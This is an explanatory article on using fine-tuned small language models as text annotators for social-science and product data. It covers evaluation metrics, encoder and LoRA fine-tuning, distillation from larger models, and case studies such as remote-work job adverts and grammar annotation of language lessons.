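# Validating Fine-Tuned Small Language Models as Text Annotators Against Human Coders and Larger Models

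## What does it mean to use a small model as a text annotator?

Text annotation means assigning a category or score to a text, or marking a span within it, according to written rules. Political scientists annotate speeches by topic, psychologists annotate messages by emotion, and economists annotate job adverts by the conditions they offer. Researchers can then count and compare the labels. Historically, people did this by reading the texts themselves, which limits how much text a study can cover. With a small language model, researchers can cover more. They have people label a few thousand texts, train the model to reproduce those labels, and run it on the rest of the collection, which may hold millions or billions of texts.

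A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, which *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) likens to the coefficients of a very large logistic regression. Small models here have roughly 100 million to a few billion parameters and run on one ordinary graphics processor. They come in two designs. An encoder converts a whole text into a list of numbers, from which a final layer computes a probability for each label on a fixed list. A generative model produces text by predicting the next word or piece of a word. To annotate with a generative model, a researcher gives it the text and a question and uses its continuation, such as "specific" or "vague", as the label.

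A project can choose among three kinds of annotator, which learn its written rules, called the codebook, in different ways. A human coder (an expert, a trained assistant or a paid crowd worker) reads the codebook and applies it. A larger model, meaning a general-purpose system with tens of billions of parameters or more, receives the codebook in its instructions. This is called prompting, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. A fine-tuned small model usually receives no codebook. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on labelled examples of one task, so the model learns the rules only from those labels. If the coders misread a rule, the model learns the misreading. The three kinds overlap a little. For example, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) prompts a small generative model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, to label job adverts without fine-tuning it.

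### From a concept to an estimate

Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Remote Work across Jobs, Companies, and Space*, measured how many employers offer remote work in job adverts, using more than 250 million online adverts from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Hansen, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Remote Work Across Jobs, Companies and Space*, extended the study to nearly 600 million adverts, running to June 2026. The work followed steps that most projects of this kind share.

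"Remote work" is too loose a concept to label by, so the codebook reduced it to one question: does the text explicitly offer the right to work remotely at least one day a week? A hybrid job therefore counts, while an advert that does not mention remote work is a "no", even if everyone in the trade works from home. *Who Is the Regression About?* counts only fully remote jobs, so a post with two days a week at home is positive under the codebook but negative under that paper's instructions. Both labels are correct under their own definitions, but the resulting percentages measure different things.

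Hansen and colleagues then had people label a sample of the advert text. Adverts are long (the median is 347 words) and mostly about things other than remote work, so they cut the adverts into fragments of about 45 words and drew 10,000 of them. A purely random sample would have contained few offers of remote work, so they took a quarter from fragments with known remote-work keywords, a quarter from fragments with looser terms such as "remote" or "home", a quarter from fragments likely to confuse a classifier ("nursing home", "home repairs"), and a quarter at random from the rest. The labellers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who first had to label 20 trial fragments with at most one mistake. Three workers read every fragment, and all three agreed on 92.4% of them.

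The team then took DistilBERT, an encoder with 66 million parameters, trained it further on 900,000 unlabelled fragments to adapt it to the language of job adverts, and fine-tuned it on the workers' labels. The resulting model gives each fragment in the corpus a probability. The team counted a fragment as a "yes" if its probability was 0.5 or more, and counted an advert as offering remote work if at least one of its fragments was a "yes". The cut-off hardly matters, since only 1.2% of fragments in the 2026 version score between 0.1 and 0.9.

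The last step is the downstream estimate, the figure the study was designed to produce. In the 2026 version, the share of American adverts offering remote work rises from about 3.5% in 2019 to between 9% and 10% in mid-2026, and the British share rises from about 2% to nearly 17%. The team calculated these shares from the labels after reweighting every country's adverts to the American mix of occupations, so that a country does not appear to offer more remote work just because it is hiring more office workers.

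### Training, validation and test texts

A model can reproduce the labels of the texts it was trained on without labelling new ones well. Researchers therefore split the labelled texts into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to choose between versions of the model, such as those trained with different settings. They don't use the test set until training and selection are finished, and only the score on it indicates how well the model is likely to label unseen text of the same kind.

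Hansen and colleagues used 5,950 fragments for training and 4,050 for testing. They chose the settings by three-fold cross-validation instead of using a fixed validation set, training on two parts of the training fragments and scoring on the third in rotation. They tried 18 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best average score. Before labelling the corpus, they trained once more on all the human labels, including those for the test fragments. This is common practice and should, if anything, improve the model, but it means that nobody has tested the exact model behind the published series on labels it wasn't trained on.

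Prompting a model still requires splitting the labelled texts, even though it involves no training. Someone who tries ten prompts on the same labelled texts and reports the best score will tend to report one inflated by luck. Fang and colleagues recommend using 10–20% of the labelled texts to develop prompts, 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidates, and the remaining 20–30% to score the winner once. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, suggest at least 100 to 200 random texts for development and another 100 to 200 for evaluation. These samples are small for a rare category. If 2% of texts belong to it, 200 random texts contain about four examples.

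### Counting the errors

With a yes-or-no label, each test text falls into one of four cells, and the table of their counts is the confusion matrix. The counts below are approximate and reproduce the rates that Hansen and colleagues report for their model on the 4,050 test fragments.

| | Human coders: remote work offered | Human coders: not offered |
|---|---|---|
| **Model: offered** | 1,100 (true positives) | 39 (false positives) |
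| **Model: not offered** | 34 (false negatives) | 2,877 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is the share of all texts on which the model and the coders agree: 3,977 of 4,050, or 98%. Precision is the share of the model's positives that deserve the label, 1,100 of 1,139, or 0.97. Recall is the share of deserving texts that the model found, 1,100 of 1,134, also 0.97. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two,

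F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low whenever either part is low; here it is 0.97. Macro-F1 computes an F1 for each label in turn and takes the plain average, so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. With "not offered" scoring 0.99, the macro-F1 of this table is 0.98.

Accuracy is the easiest of these to misread. About 28% of the test fragments offer remote work, because the team deliberately looked for such fragments, but only about 2.27% of the corpus does. A program that always answered "not offered" would be almost 98% accurate on the corpus and would find nothing. Precision also depends on how common the label is. If 227 of 10,000 fragments truly offer remote work, then at the error rates in the table the model finds 220 of them but also wrongly flags about 131 of the other 9,773. Precision drops to 0.63 and F1 to 0.76, the figures that Hansen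 and colleagues give for the corpus, even though the model is the same.

The 0.63 is a rough figure because it treats 2.27%, the share of fragments the model flagged, as the true share. If that were the true share, a model with these error rates would have flagged about 3.5%. Either the true share is lower, which would make precision worse, or the model makes fewer false positives on ordinary fragments than on the test sample, which included deliberately tricky ones. The 2019 results support the second explanation. With about six fragments per advert, a false-positive rate of 1.3% per fragment would wrongly flag up to 8% of adverts, but the model flagged only 0.8% to 1.5% of adverts that year in Australia, Canada and New Zealand.

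### How researchers came to use models as annotators

Computer-aided annotation began with dictionaries, lists of words whose presence decides the label, which go back at least to the 1960s. They are easy to apply and inspect, but they ignore context: "requires a Home Office work permit" contains a remote-work keyword but concerns immigration. Researchers still use them. *Remote Work* (2026), a study of digital product innovation, uses a search list that runs from "telecommuting" to "video call", although the researchers acknowledge that keywords alone are insufficient, since an advert may mention remote work to forbid it. Supervised classifiers came next. Researchers hand-coded some texts and fitted a statistical model, often a logistic regression on word counts, to predict the codes. From about 2019, social scientists began to replace the word counts with pretrained encoders such as Google's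 BERT and to fine-tune them; Lin and Zhang list applications to populism, propaganda and anti-Chinese sentiment. On the same test of remote-work fragments, the dictionary reaches an F1 of 0.74, logistic regression 0.81 and the fine-tuned encoder 0.97.

Prompting became a serious alternative in 2023. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave the same codebooks to GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, and to Mechanical Turk workers, and had both label tweets and news articles from a set of 6,183. Judged against labels from trained political science students, the model was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the workers on average, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost per label. But its accuracy on the simplest tasks, deciding whether a text was relevant, ranged from 59% to 83%, and the score covered only texts on which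 both students had agreed, which leaves out many of the hard ones. The crowd workers were also a weak baseline. Two of them gave the same label only 56% of the time, while the workers whom Hansen and colleagues had screened agreed more than 90% of the time, though on an easier question. Gilardi and colleagues did not test a fine-tuned model.

*Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2023) compared 13 prompted models, up to GPT-4, with a fine-tuned encoder, RoBERTa-large, on some twenty labelling tasks from the social sciences, using at most 500 test texts for each. The fine-tuned encoder had the higher macro-F1 on 14 of the 19 tasks with a clear score for both. On the political ideology of news articles, it scored 85.1 against 51.5 for the best prompted model. The gap on emotions was under one point, and on stance the prompted models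 did better, 76.0 to 36.1. The prompted models did worst where the codebook gave a word a technical meaning. When classifying veiled hate speech, for example, GPT-3.5 defaulted to the everyday category "stereotype" where the experts had used narrower ones such as "white grievance". The comparison somewhat favoured fine-tuning, because the encoder had labelled examples and tuned settings, while the prompts were only what a competent non-specialist might write.

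Both 2023 results are out of date because the prompted models have changed. On the remote-work test, GPT-3 mislabelled 6% of the fragments in the 2023 version of the study, and the fine-tuned encoder mislabelled 2%. In the 2026 version, GPT-5.5 also mislabels only 2%, without being given any examples. The fine-tuned model still leads once the scores are adjusted to the corpus, with an F1 of 0.76 against 0.70, but the wide gap of 2023 is gone.

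### Two separate questions

All the scores so far measure how well the labels agree with people's. Researchers often adjust this agreement for chance and report it as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha. But a study usually uses the labels to estimate a percentage, trend or group difference. Good agreement makes that estimate more likely to be right, but errors concentrated in one period or group can still bias it.

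After early 2020, many job adverts gained a field asking whether home working was allowed, often with the answer "no", and the remote-work dictionary counted the field as an offer. Its errors therefore increased just as the amount of remote work on offer began to change. According to the dictionary, remote work in American adverts surged, peaked in early 2021 and then fell sharply, whereas the fine-tuned model showed it rising modestly at first and continuing to rise. The two methods also disagree about which occupation changed most between 2019 and 2022, with one ranking food preparation first and the other computing.

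The fine-tuned model is far more credible, but its test score does not show that the estimate is accurate either, because the score was measured on fragments rather than whole adverts. The 10,000 labelled fragments also stop in the third quarter of 2021, while the series runs to June 2026. Some choices unrelated to labelling change the result too. With identical labels, the British share for 2025 is 16.1% without reweighting, 14.9% with the American mix of occupations and 19.1% with Britain's own mix from 2019. Hansen and colleagues do offer evidence on the estimate itself, since their shares correlate at 0.70 to 0.93 with American census surveys of people working from home, across cities, states and occupations. This is good support for the ranking of places and jobs but much weaker evidence for the level, because a method that doubled every share would produce the same correlations.

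## How is a small model trained to annotate?

Fine-tuning repeats the same steps on small batches of labelled texts. The training program runs the model on a batch, uses a formula (the loss) to turn the model's mistakes into one number, and adjusts each trainable parameter slightly to lower that number. One pass through all the training texts is an epoch, and most projects need only a few. Encoders and generative models use different losses because they produce different kinds of output.

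### Encoders

An encoder splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's BERT places a special marker at the front and reads at most 512 tokens. Each layer recomputes a list of numbers for every token using all the other tokens. The last layer's list for the marker, called h, represents the whole text and has 768 numbers in the base version of BERT. According to *BERT* (2018), the paper that introduced the model, h is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until someone fine-tunes the model on a task.

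To get labels out of h, a researcher adds one layer, a table of weights with a row w for each label. *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) gives the standard recipe. Multiplying h by a label's row gives that label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p(c | h) = exp(w_c · h) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h)

For a yes-or-no label, this layer adds 1,536 parameters to the 110 million that BERT already has. The loss is the cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right label:

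L = −(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | h_i)

where N is the number of texts and y_i is the label of text i. A text adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gave its label a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the probability was 0.01, so confident mistakes weigh most. A coder's mistake counts against the model in the same way. Training normally adjusts the whole encoder along with the new layer.

The softmax makes labels compete, which is wrong for a codebook that lets one speech be about both immigration and the economy. In that case the researcher gives each label its own yes-or-no probability, using the sigmoid function, and adds up the losses:

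p_k = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_k · h))

L = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_k [ y_ik log p_ik + (1 − y_ik) log(1 − p_ik) ]

where y_ik is 1 if label k applies to text i and 0 if it does not.

Other codebooks require marking spans within a text instead of labeling the whole text. Usually, the model classifies each token as the beginning of a span, inside one, or outside all spans (BIO tagging). *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model* (2026), a study of a French encoder, does this with the same small classification layer and a longer list of labels. Plain BIO tags cannot represent overlapping spans because each token gets only one tag.

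The training settings also matter, though less than the labels. The *BERT* experiments used batches of 32 texts, three epochs and a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) between 0.00002 and 0.00005, which the team chose using validation data. The larger version of BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so the team trained it several times from different random starting points and kept the best run. A project with 1,000 labelled texts is likely to see the same instability, and a score from a single run may be partly luck.

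### Generative models and LoRA

A generative model has no fixed list of labels. Each training example consists of a prompt that contains the text, followed by the answer the model should give. Alizadeh, Kubli and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source LLMs for Text Annotation*, put the codebook and a tweet in the prompt and used a single letter as the answer, such as "A" for relevant and "B" for irrelevant. The loss is again a negative log-probability, now summed over the tokens of the answer:

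L = −Σ_(x,y) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y_t is token t of the answer, and y_<t denotes the correct answer tokens before it. The model reads the prompt, but the loss counts only errors in predicting the answer. If the loss also counted the prompt's tokens, a one-letter label after a 300-token prompt would contribute a tiny share of it, and training would mostly teach the model to predict the text of codebooks and tweets.

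Adjusting every parameter of a model with several billion of them takes a lot of memory, because the training program must keep extra records for each parameter it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each chosen matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices:

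W = W₀ + (α/r) B A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 16, and the constant α scales the correction. A 1,024 by 1,024 matrix holds about a million numbers, while A and B together hold about 33,000 at rank 16. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. After training, the researcher can add the correction to W₀, and the finished model runs as fast as the original.

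LoRA rests on the hypothesis that adapting a model to one task changes its weight matrices in only a few independent directions. Consistent with this, RoBERTa-base averaged 87.2 on eight standard language tasks with LoRA, which trained 0.3 million parameters, and 86.4 with full fine-tuning, which trained all 125 million. One small task accounts for the whole difference, and Hu and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from earlier work, so the safest conclusion is that LoRA loses little or no accuracy. Alizadeh and colleagues combined LoRA with quantization, storing the frozen weights in 4 bits each instead of 32.

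The choice between the two designs should depend on the codebook. An encoder gives each label a probability and can never return a label outside its list. A generative model can return several labels, quote the words that justify them and write an explanation, but it can also return something that fits no category. Asking it how sure it is does not help much, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes the confidence that large language models state in words as "notoriously poorly calibrated".

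### Where the training labels come from

Human coders are the obvious source of training labels, but they are expensive. The alternative is distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) labels the training texts and the small model (the student) learns from those labels.

Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, compared the two on 14 yes-or-no tasks from published social science, such as whether a speech in the US Congress concerns immigration. The human labels sat in password-protected archives, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have met them in its own training. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken refined GPT-4's prompt on 250 human-labelled texts and had it label 1,000 more. They then trained three encoders on GPT-4's labels or on human ones, and tested every version on another 1,000 human-labelled texts. These are the median scores across the tasks:

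| Annotator | Training labels | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, prompted | none | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 1,000 human | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| BERT | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 human | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 human | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 GPT-4 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

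Pangakis and Wolken concluded that classifiers trained on GPT-4's labels perform comparably to those trained on human labels, with a median gap in F1 of 0.039. BERT's gap is the same, but DistilBERT's is 0.10 and RoBERTa's is 0.13, which are harder to call comparable. The gap also varied a good deal by task. BERT scored 0.85 with either kind of label on sentences about the future in party manifestos. It scored 0.62 with human labels and 0.34 with GPT-4's on references to political groups in news headlines and social media posts.

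The precision and recall columns matter more than the F1 scores, because two classifiers with nearly the same F1 can flag very different percentages of texts. GPT-4 flagged too many. While refining the prompts, Pangakis and Wolken found that it labeled a speech as being about immigration whenever it mentioned a foreign country. BERT learned to flag too many texts from GPT-4's labels. A classifier with BERT's median scores after that training would flag about one and a half times as many texts as it should, while one with BERT's scores after training on human labels would flag about three quarters of the right number.

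Pangakis and Wolken had GPT-4 label each text three times and dropped the roughly 15% on which its answers varied. This did not help the students, whose average F1 fell by 0.004. Students seem to average out random noise, but this kind of filter misses errors that GPT-4 makes every time, and a student cannot tell those errors from rules of the codebook. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a student would magnify them. In GPT-4's favour, the test labels came from the same coding projects as the human training labels, so a classifier trained on those human labels could learn the coders' quirks as well as the codebook and score higher for both.

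Two 2026 studies compare training on human labels with training on labels from models newer than GPT-4. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained four encoders to detect hate speech on TikTok. With 3,800 labels from a GPT model, the encoders did as well as with 3,800 human labels or slightly better; with labels from a Qwen model, they did slightly worse. With 24,774 GPT labels, which cost a tenth as much as the 3,800 human ones, three of the four encoders beat their human-trained versions by 0.024 to 0.045 in macro-F1. In *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026), models trained on 1,497 human-labeled tweets scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1 than models trained on the same number of machine-labeled tweets. Using 7.6 times as many machine labels only narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points, as expected if some of the teacher model's errors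 were systematic. More labels can therefore make up for a weaker teacher to an extent that depends on the task.

Distillation usually combines human and model labels. In Pangakis and Wolken's workflow, people label the texts used to tune the prompt and test the classifier, and the teacher model labels only the training texts. This saves most of the human effort on training data, but the project still needs enough human labels to check whether the teacher applies the codebook correctly.

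### How many examples are enough?

Alizadeh and colleagues trained generative models on 50 to 1,500 human-labelled tweets and news articles, across 11 tasks that included topic, stance and framing. Only one of their open models, FLAN-T5 XL with about 3 billion parameters, was small in the sense used here; the others had 13 to 70 billion. FLAN-T5 XL's accuracy rose by an average of 7.7% with 50 examples and 12.4% with 100. The gains for GPT-3.5, fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service, were 15.7% and 19.1%. FLAN-T5 XL came close to prompted GPT-3.5 at about 250 examples and, once fine-tuned, matched or beat it on all tasks but one. The researchers therefore recommended 250 training examples for an open model and 50 for GPT-3.5.

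The advice is too optimistic as a general rule. Like Gilardi and colleagues, Alizadeh and colleagues scored the models only on texts where the two human annotators agreed. Some of their test sets were also small. One had 100 tweets, and at that size an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

Pangakis and Wolken found that BERT's median F1 was 0.34 with 250 human labels, against 0.62 with 1,000. With 250, it identified none of the test set's positive texts for references to race or ethnicity. Only about 3% of those texts were positive, so a random 250 would contain about seven positive examples to learn from. FLAN-T5 XL had an advantage here because it could follow written instructions before fine-tuning and had the codebook in its prompt, while an encoder learns the task only from the examples. For a rare category, the number of positive examples is a better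 guide than the total to whether there is enough training data, which is one reason to oversample likely positives, as the remote-work team did.

### A full example: grammar in language lessons

The most complete recent account of such a project is *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026), from the online language-tutoring company Preply. It describes a system that reads transcripts of English lessons and records which of 34 grammar concepts, from articles to reported speech, each learner gets right and wrong.

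The annotator receives a learner's utterance and a corrected version from another language model. It must return every concept the learner attempted. For each, it gives the exact words where the concept appears, a verdict of correct or incorrect and, for errors, a short explanation for the learner. Suppose a learner says "I live here since two years", and the correction reads "I have lived here for two years". One annotation might name the present perfect, mark the word "live", call it incorrect and explain why. The quoted words, or span, must be continuous so that the app can highlight them. Real utterances average five or six annotations each. An encoder could identify the concepts and perhaps the spans, but the explanations require a generative model.

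Preply first prompted GPT-5.4 to do the task. The prompt took 3,810 tokens to define the concepts, edge cases and examples, and the service had to process all of them with every request. The team therefore decided to train a small model on GPT-5.4's labels, after considerable work on them.

The team began with 100,000 records from the pilot. Half were chosen at random, and the other half had labels that looked suspicious because they had too many or too few annotations for their length or left much of the sentence unmarked. A conventional grammar-analysis program listed the articles, verb forms and tenses in each sentence, and the team gave that list to GPT-5.4 along with the word-by-word differences between the learner's sentence and its correction. GPT-5.4 then reviewed its earlier annotations and could keep, correct, delete or add to them. Finally, fixed rules threw out any annotation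 with an invalid label or a span that did not appear word for word in the learner's sentence, and checked that errors had explanations and other annotations did not.

Real lessons contain few examples of the past perfect, and learners use most common structures correctly. To fill these gaps, the team created 90,000 synthetic records. They stripped the words from real annotated sentences, leaving only a sequence of concepts marked correct or incorrect. They sampled some of these skeletons evenly and chose others because they contained errors or rare concepts. They also changed a few correct concepts into errors, for instance by planning a present continuous where the context requires a present perfect continuous. GPT-5.4 wrote a learner-like sentence to fit each skeleton, and the team checked the result with the same kind of rules. Planning the error before writing the sentence produces more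 natural mistakes than adding an error to a finished sentence. After removing duplicates and anything that appeared in the benchmarks, the team had about 187,000 training texts.

The team fine-tuned two open Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters, using LoRA and computing the loss only on the answer. They kept the long prompt for the 4B model to check what the smaller one might lose. The 0.8B model, which Preply deployed, got a 375-token prompt with the concept names, the output format and a few brief rules. It had to learn the rest of the codebook from the examples, so the team gave it a LoRA rank of 128 instead of 16. The short prompt makes the model cheaper to run but the codebook harder to change. To redefine a concept, Preply would need to relabel data and retrain, whereas with a prompted model it could edit a paragraph of the prompt.

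#### Results

The team tested the models on two benchmarks. One has 689 utterances in the proportions found in ordinary lessons. The other has 2,977, and 95.6% of them contain a learner error, because the team most wanted to know whether the system misses errors. Two people annotated each benchmark independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The team scored the answers at three levels: the right concept; the right concept and exact span; and the right concept, exact span and verdict. The table gives precision and recall, in percent, at the loosest and strictest levels.

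| Model | Ordinary lessons: concept only | Ordinary lessons: strict | Error-rich: concept only | Error-rich: strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 82.3 / 76.4 | 67.8 / 62.9 | 84.9 / 74.3 | 67.0 / 58.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 87.7 / 89.7 | 74.4 / 76.0 | 89.7 / 86.6 | 75.0 / 72.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 91.3 / 93.8 | 81.3 / 83.5 | 92.5 / 90.3 | 80.8 / 78.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, fine-tuned | 91.7 / 94.4 | 82.7 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 91.6 | 82.6 / 80.9 |

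The fine-tuned 0.8B model beats its teacher by 15 to 22 points on the strict measure and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol by about 8 or 9. It costs about a sixteenth as much to run as GPT-5.4. Without fine-tuning, its strict recall was only 0.2%.

Part of the lead probably comes from learning annotation conventions, since English grammar doesn't determine whether the span in the invented example should be "live" or "I live". The 0.8B model's F1 for exact spans fell from 87.6 to 62.9 on 200 sentences that GPT-5.5 had written and annotated under different rules for span boundaries, but its score for roughly overlapping spans barely changed. A model trained on thousands of examples learns these conventions, while a prompted model has to infer them from its instructions. That would explain why GPT-5.6 Sol is only 4 or 5 points behind on concepts alone, though that gap is still real.

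The strict scores also obscure the deployed model's weakness at finding incorrect uses, which the product exists to catch. On ordinary lessons, the model found only 56% of them when the concept, span and verdict all had to match. Its overall recall of 85% mostly reflects the correct uses, which make up more than 80% of the annotations.

#### How a student can beat its teacher

To measure how much the work on the labels had contributed, Celikik and colleagues trained the same two models on the pilot's raw labels, with the same prompts, settings and number of parameter updates. Strict recall was 37 to 41 points lower than with the full pipeline, depending on the model and benchmark. On the error-rich benchmark, the 0.8B model reached 41% recall with raw labels, compared with 81% with the full pipeline and 59% for GPT-5.4 itself. For the nine rarest concepts, the 0.8B model's recall was 21%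 with raw labels and 67% with the full pipeline, although that benchmark has only 171 examples of those concepts, including five of the rarest.

So distillation alone did not produce a student better than its teacher. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.4 labels grammar better when it reviews a sentence with a list of its verb forms and a record of what the correction changed, and that the student learned from these better labels without needing the aids itself. If so, a fair comparison with a larger model would use GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol with the same aids, which the team did not test.

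The gain may also be overstated. The raw-label training set had about 84,000 records, half as many as the full pipeline's. Because the team drew only 50,000 records at random, the set apparently included many that they had picked because the labels looked wrong. A student trained on a plain random sample of the teacher's labels might have done better. The team also introduced the review, the fixed rules and the synthetic sentences together, so nobody can tell which contributed most to the gain.

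#### A model that learned everything except the format

The team also trained an older, smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with the same settings as the 0.8B model. Its validation loss fell smoothly and levelled off, as expected. But on the larger benchmark, the program could not parse 57.4% of its outputs as annotations. The 0.8B model had one such failure in 2,977 cases.

Validation loss can fail to reveal unusable answers because, during validation, the model predicts each token after seeing the correct tokens before it. In use, it sees its own earlier tokens instead, so one missing separator can spoil everything that follows. The 0.6B model's final loss was 28.5% higher than the 0.8B model's, which hinted at a problem but didn't show that most of its answers would be unusable. The two models belong to different generations of Qwen, so size may not be the cause. A project that trains a generative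 annotator should have it write full answers for the validation texts and count the failures before choosing a version. Preply's service also checks every answer in production and sends failures to GPT-5.4.

#### What outsiders can't check

Celikik and colleagues trained each configuration once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test texts but not for random variation between training runs. The 0.8B model's lead of one or two points over the 4B model is therefore weak evidence that the smaller model is better. The two models also had different prompts and settings.

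GPT-5.4 reviewed the real records and wrote the synthetic ones, and the team acknowledges that GPT-5.4's systematic biases may persist where the benchmarks can't reveal them. The human benchmarks guard against the simplest form of this problem, a student that merely agrees with its teacher. They are less useful for judging the explanations, which a human audit found acceptable about 95% of the time for each of the three systems it covered. The team did not measure the effect of speech-recognition errors, which could turn a correct sentence into a wrong one before the annotator sees it.

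Preply has kept the lesson transcripts, annotations and prompts private. Other researchers can copy the method, but they can't rerun the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol or look at the utterances on which the models disagreed.

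## When does a fine-tuned small model match or beat a larger one?

Two 2024 papers gave opposite answers. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, fine-tuned five encoders of 125 to 435 million parameters on political texts. The best of them beat GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were prompted without examples ("zero-shot"), on all four tasks. In Törnberg (2024), *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, GPT-4 was better at guessing politicians' parties from their tweets than a fine-tuned BERT, crowd workers and three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields.

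The two results are compatible. A fine-tuned model gets most of its knowledge of the task from labelled examples, while a prompted model relies on the prompt and its original training. Which one does better depends largely on which of these sources contains the information the task requires.

### Prompts that leave out the question

Bucher and Martini set aside 200 texts per task for testing, trained each encoder three times from different random starting points, and averaged the scores. The larger models labelled every text in each dataset. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

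| Task | Best fine-tuned encoder | Best larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Is a newspaper text about the US economy positive or negative? | 0.90 | 0.84 (GPT-4) |
| Does a tweet support or oppose Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court? | 0.93 | 0.57 (Claude 3 Opus) |
| Does a German political text express anger? | 0.85 | 0.18 (GPT-4) |
| How strongly does a nationalist party oppose the European Union? | 0.82 | 0.26 (GPT-4) |

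The prompts explain much of the gap. The Kavanaugh prompt calls for a positive or negative label for the "attitudinal stance towards the given text", without mentioning Kavanaugh. A tweet praising a senator who voted against him is positive in tone but opposes his nomination, so a model given only this prompt has to guess which label the researchers want. The encoders weren't given the target either, but they were trained on about a thousand labelled tweets, from which they could learn that "positive" meant support for Kavanaugh.

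The prompt on the European Union has a similar fault. The researchers' middle category covered criticism of EU policy and calls for reform, and it held 83% of the texts, but the prompt labelled it "Pro-Leave demands". A model that correctly identified a party as wanting reform rather than exit would probably have chosen "Neutral towards Leave demands", which counted as an error.

The anger scores look like a different kind of mistake. GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus were right on only 15% of the texts, while always answering "not angry" would have been right on 71%. If the question were merely difficult, the models would do about as well as guessing, so being wrong 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question suggests that someone swapped the two labels during scoring. If so, the three larger models were right on 80% to 85% of the texts, a few points behind the encoders' 87% to 89%. Bucher and Martini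 don't raise this possibility and attribute the low scores to the difficulty of specialised tasks.

That leaves the economic news as the only clean comparison. The best encoders correctly labeled 92% of the test texts, and GPT-4 correctly labeled 87% of the full dataset. With 200 test texts, the encoders' accuracy has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so they were probably better, but perhaps not by much.

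In *Rethinking Scale* (Carammia, Iacus and Porro, 2024), a fine-tuned small model either beat or roughly matched GPT-4, depending on how GPT-4 was prompted. The task was to sort questions asked in the European Parliament into 19 policy areas, such as health and defence. LLaMA-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, classified 37.0% of the test questions correctly without training and 74.8% after fine-tuning on 1,272 questions. GPT-4 classified 36.6% correctly when the prompt asked it to pick one of the 19 areas. Its accuracy rose to 75.8% when the researchers prompted it on each area separately, letting it name a subtopic or answer "None", and then had it choose among the areas that remained. This took 20 calls per question.

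The small model was therefore either twice as accurate as GPT-4 or tied with it, depending on the prompt. The tie is approximate because the researchers scored GPT-4 on 1,964 questions and the fine-tuned model on a separate test set of 424.

The choice of larger model matters too. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, prompted six open models of 20 to 72 billion parameters on four political science tasks, using the same hardware, compression and prompt templates. The tasks were to label approval in European ministers' debates, the tone of economic news, the topic of New Zealand parliamentary speeches, and whether speeches present climate change as near or distant. A different model came first on each task. On average, Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters) and GPT OSS, the smallest of the six, did best, while Llama 3.1 (70 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (72 billion) came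 last.

Performance did not rise steadily with size within a family of models either. The DeepSeek R1 family peaked at 8 billion parameters and then dropped sharply. McLaren and colleagues attributed part of this to DeepSeek building the 8-billion version from a Llama model and most of the others from Qwen models. Changes to the prompt had equally unpredictable effects. On the climate task, Llama 3.1 had an F1 of 0.57 with examples and a standard prompt, 0.23 when the prompt also described it as an expert political scientist, and 0.64 when the prompt encouraged it to reason step by step. Adding examples to the prompt raised DeepSeek R1's F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 but lowered GPT OSS's.

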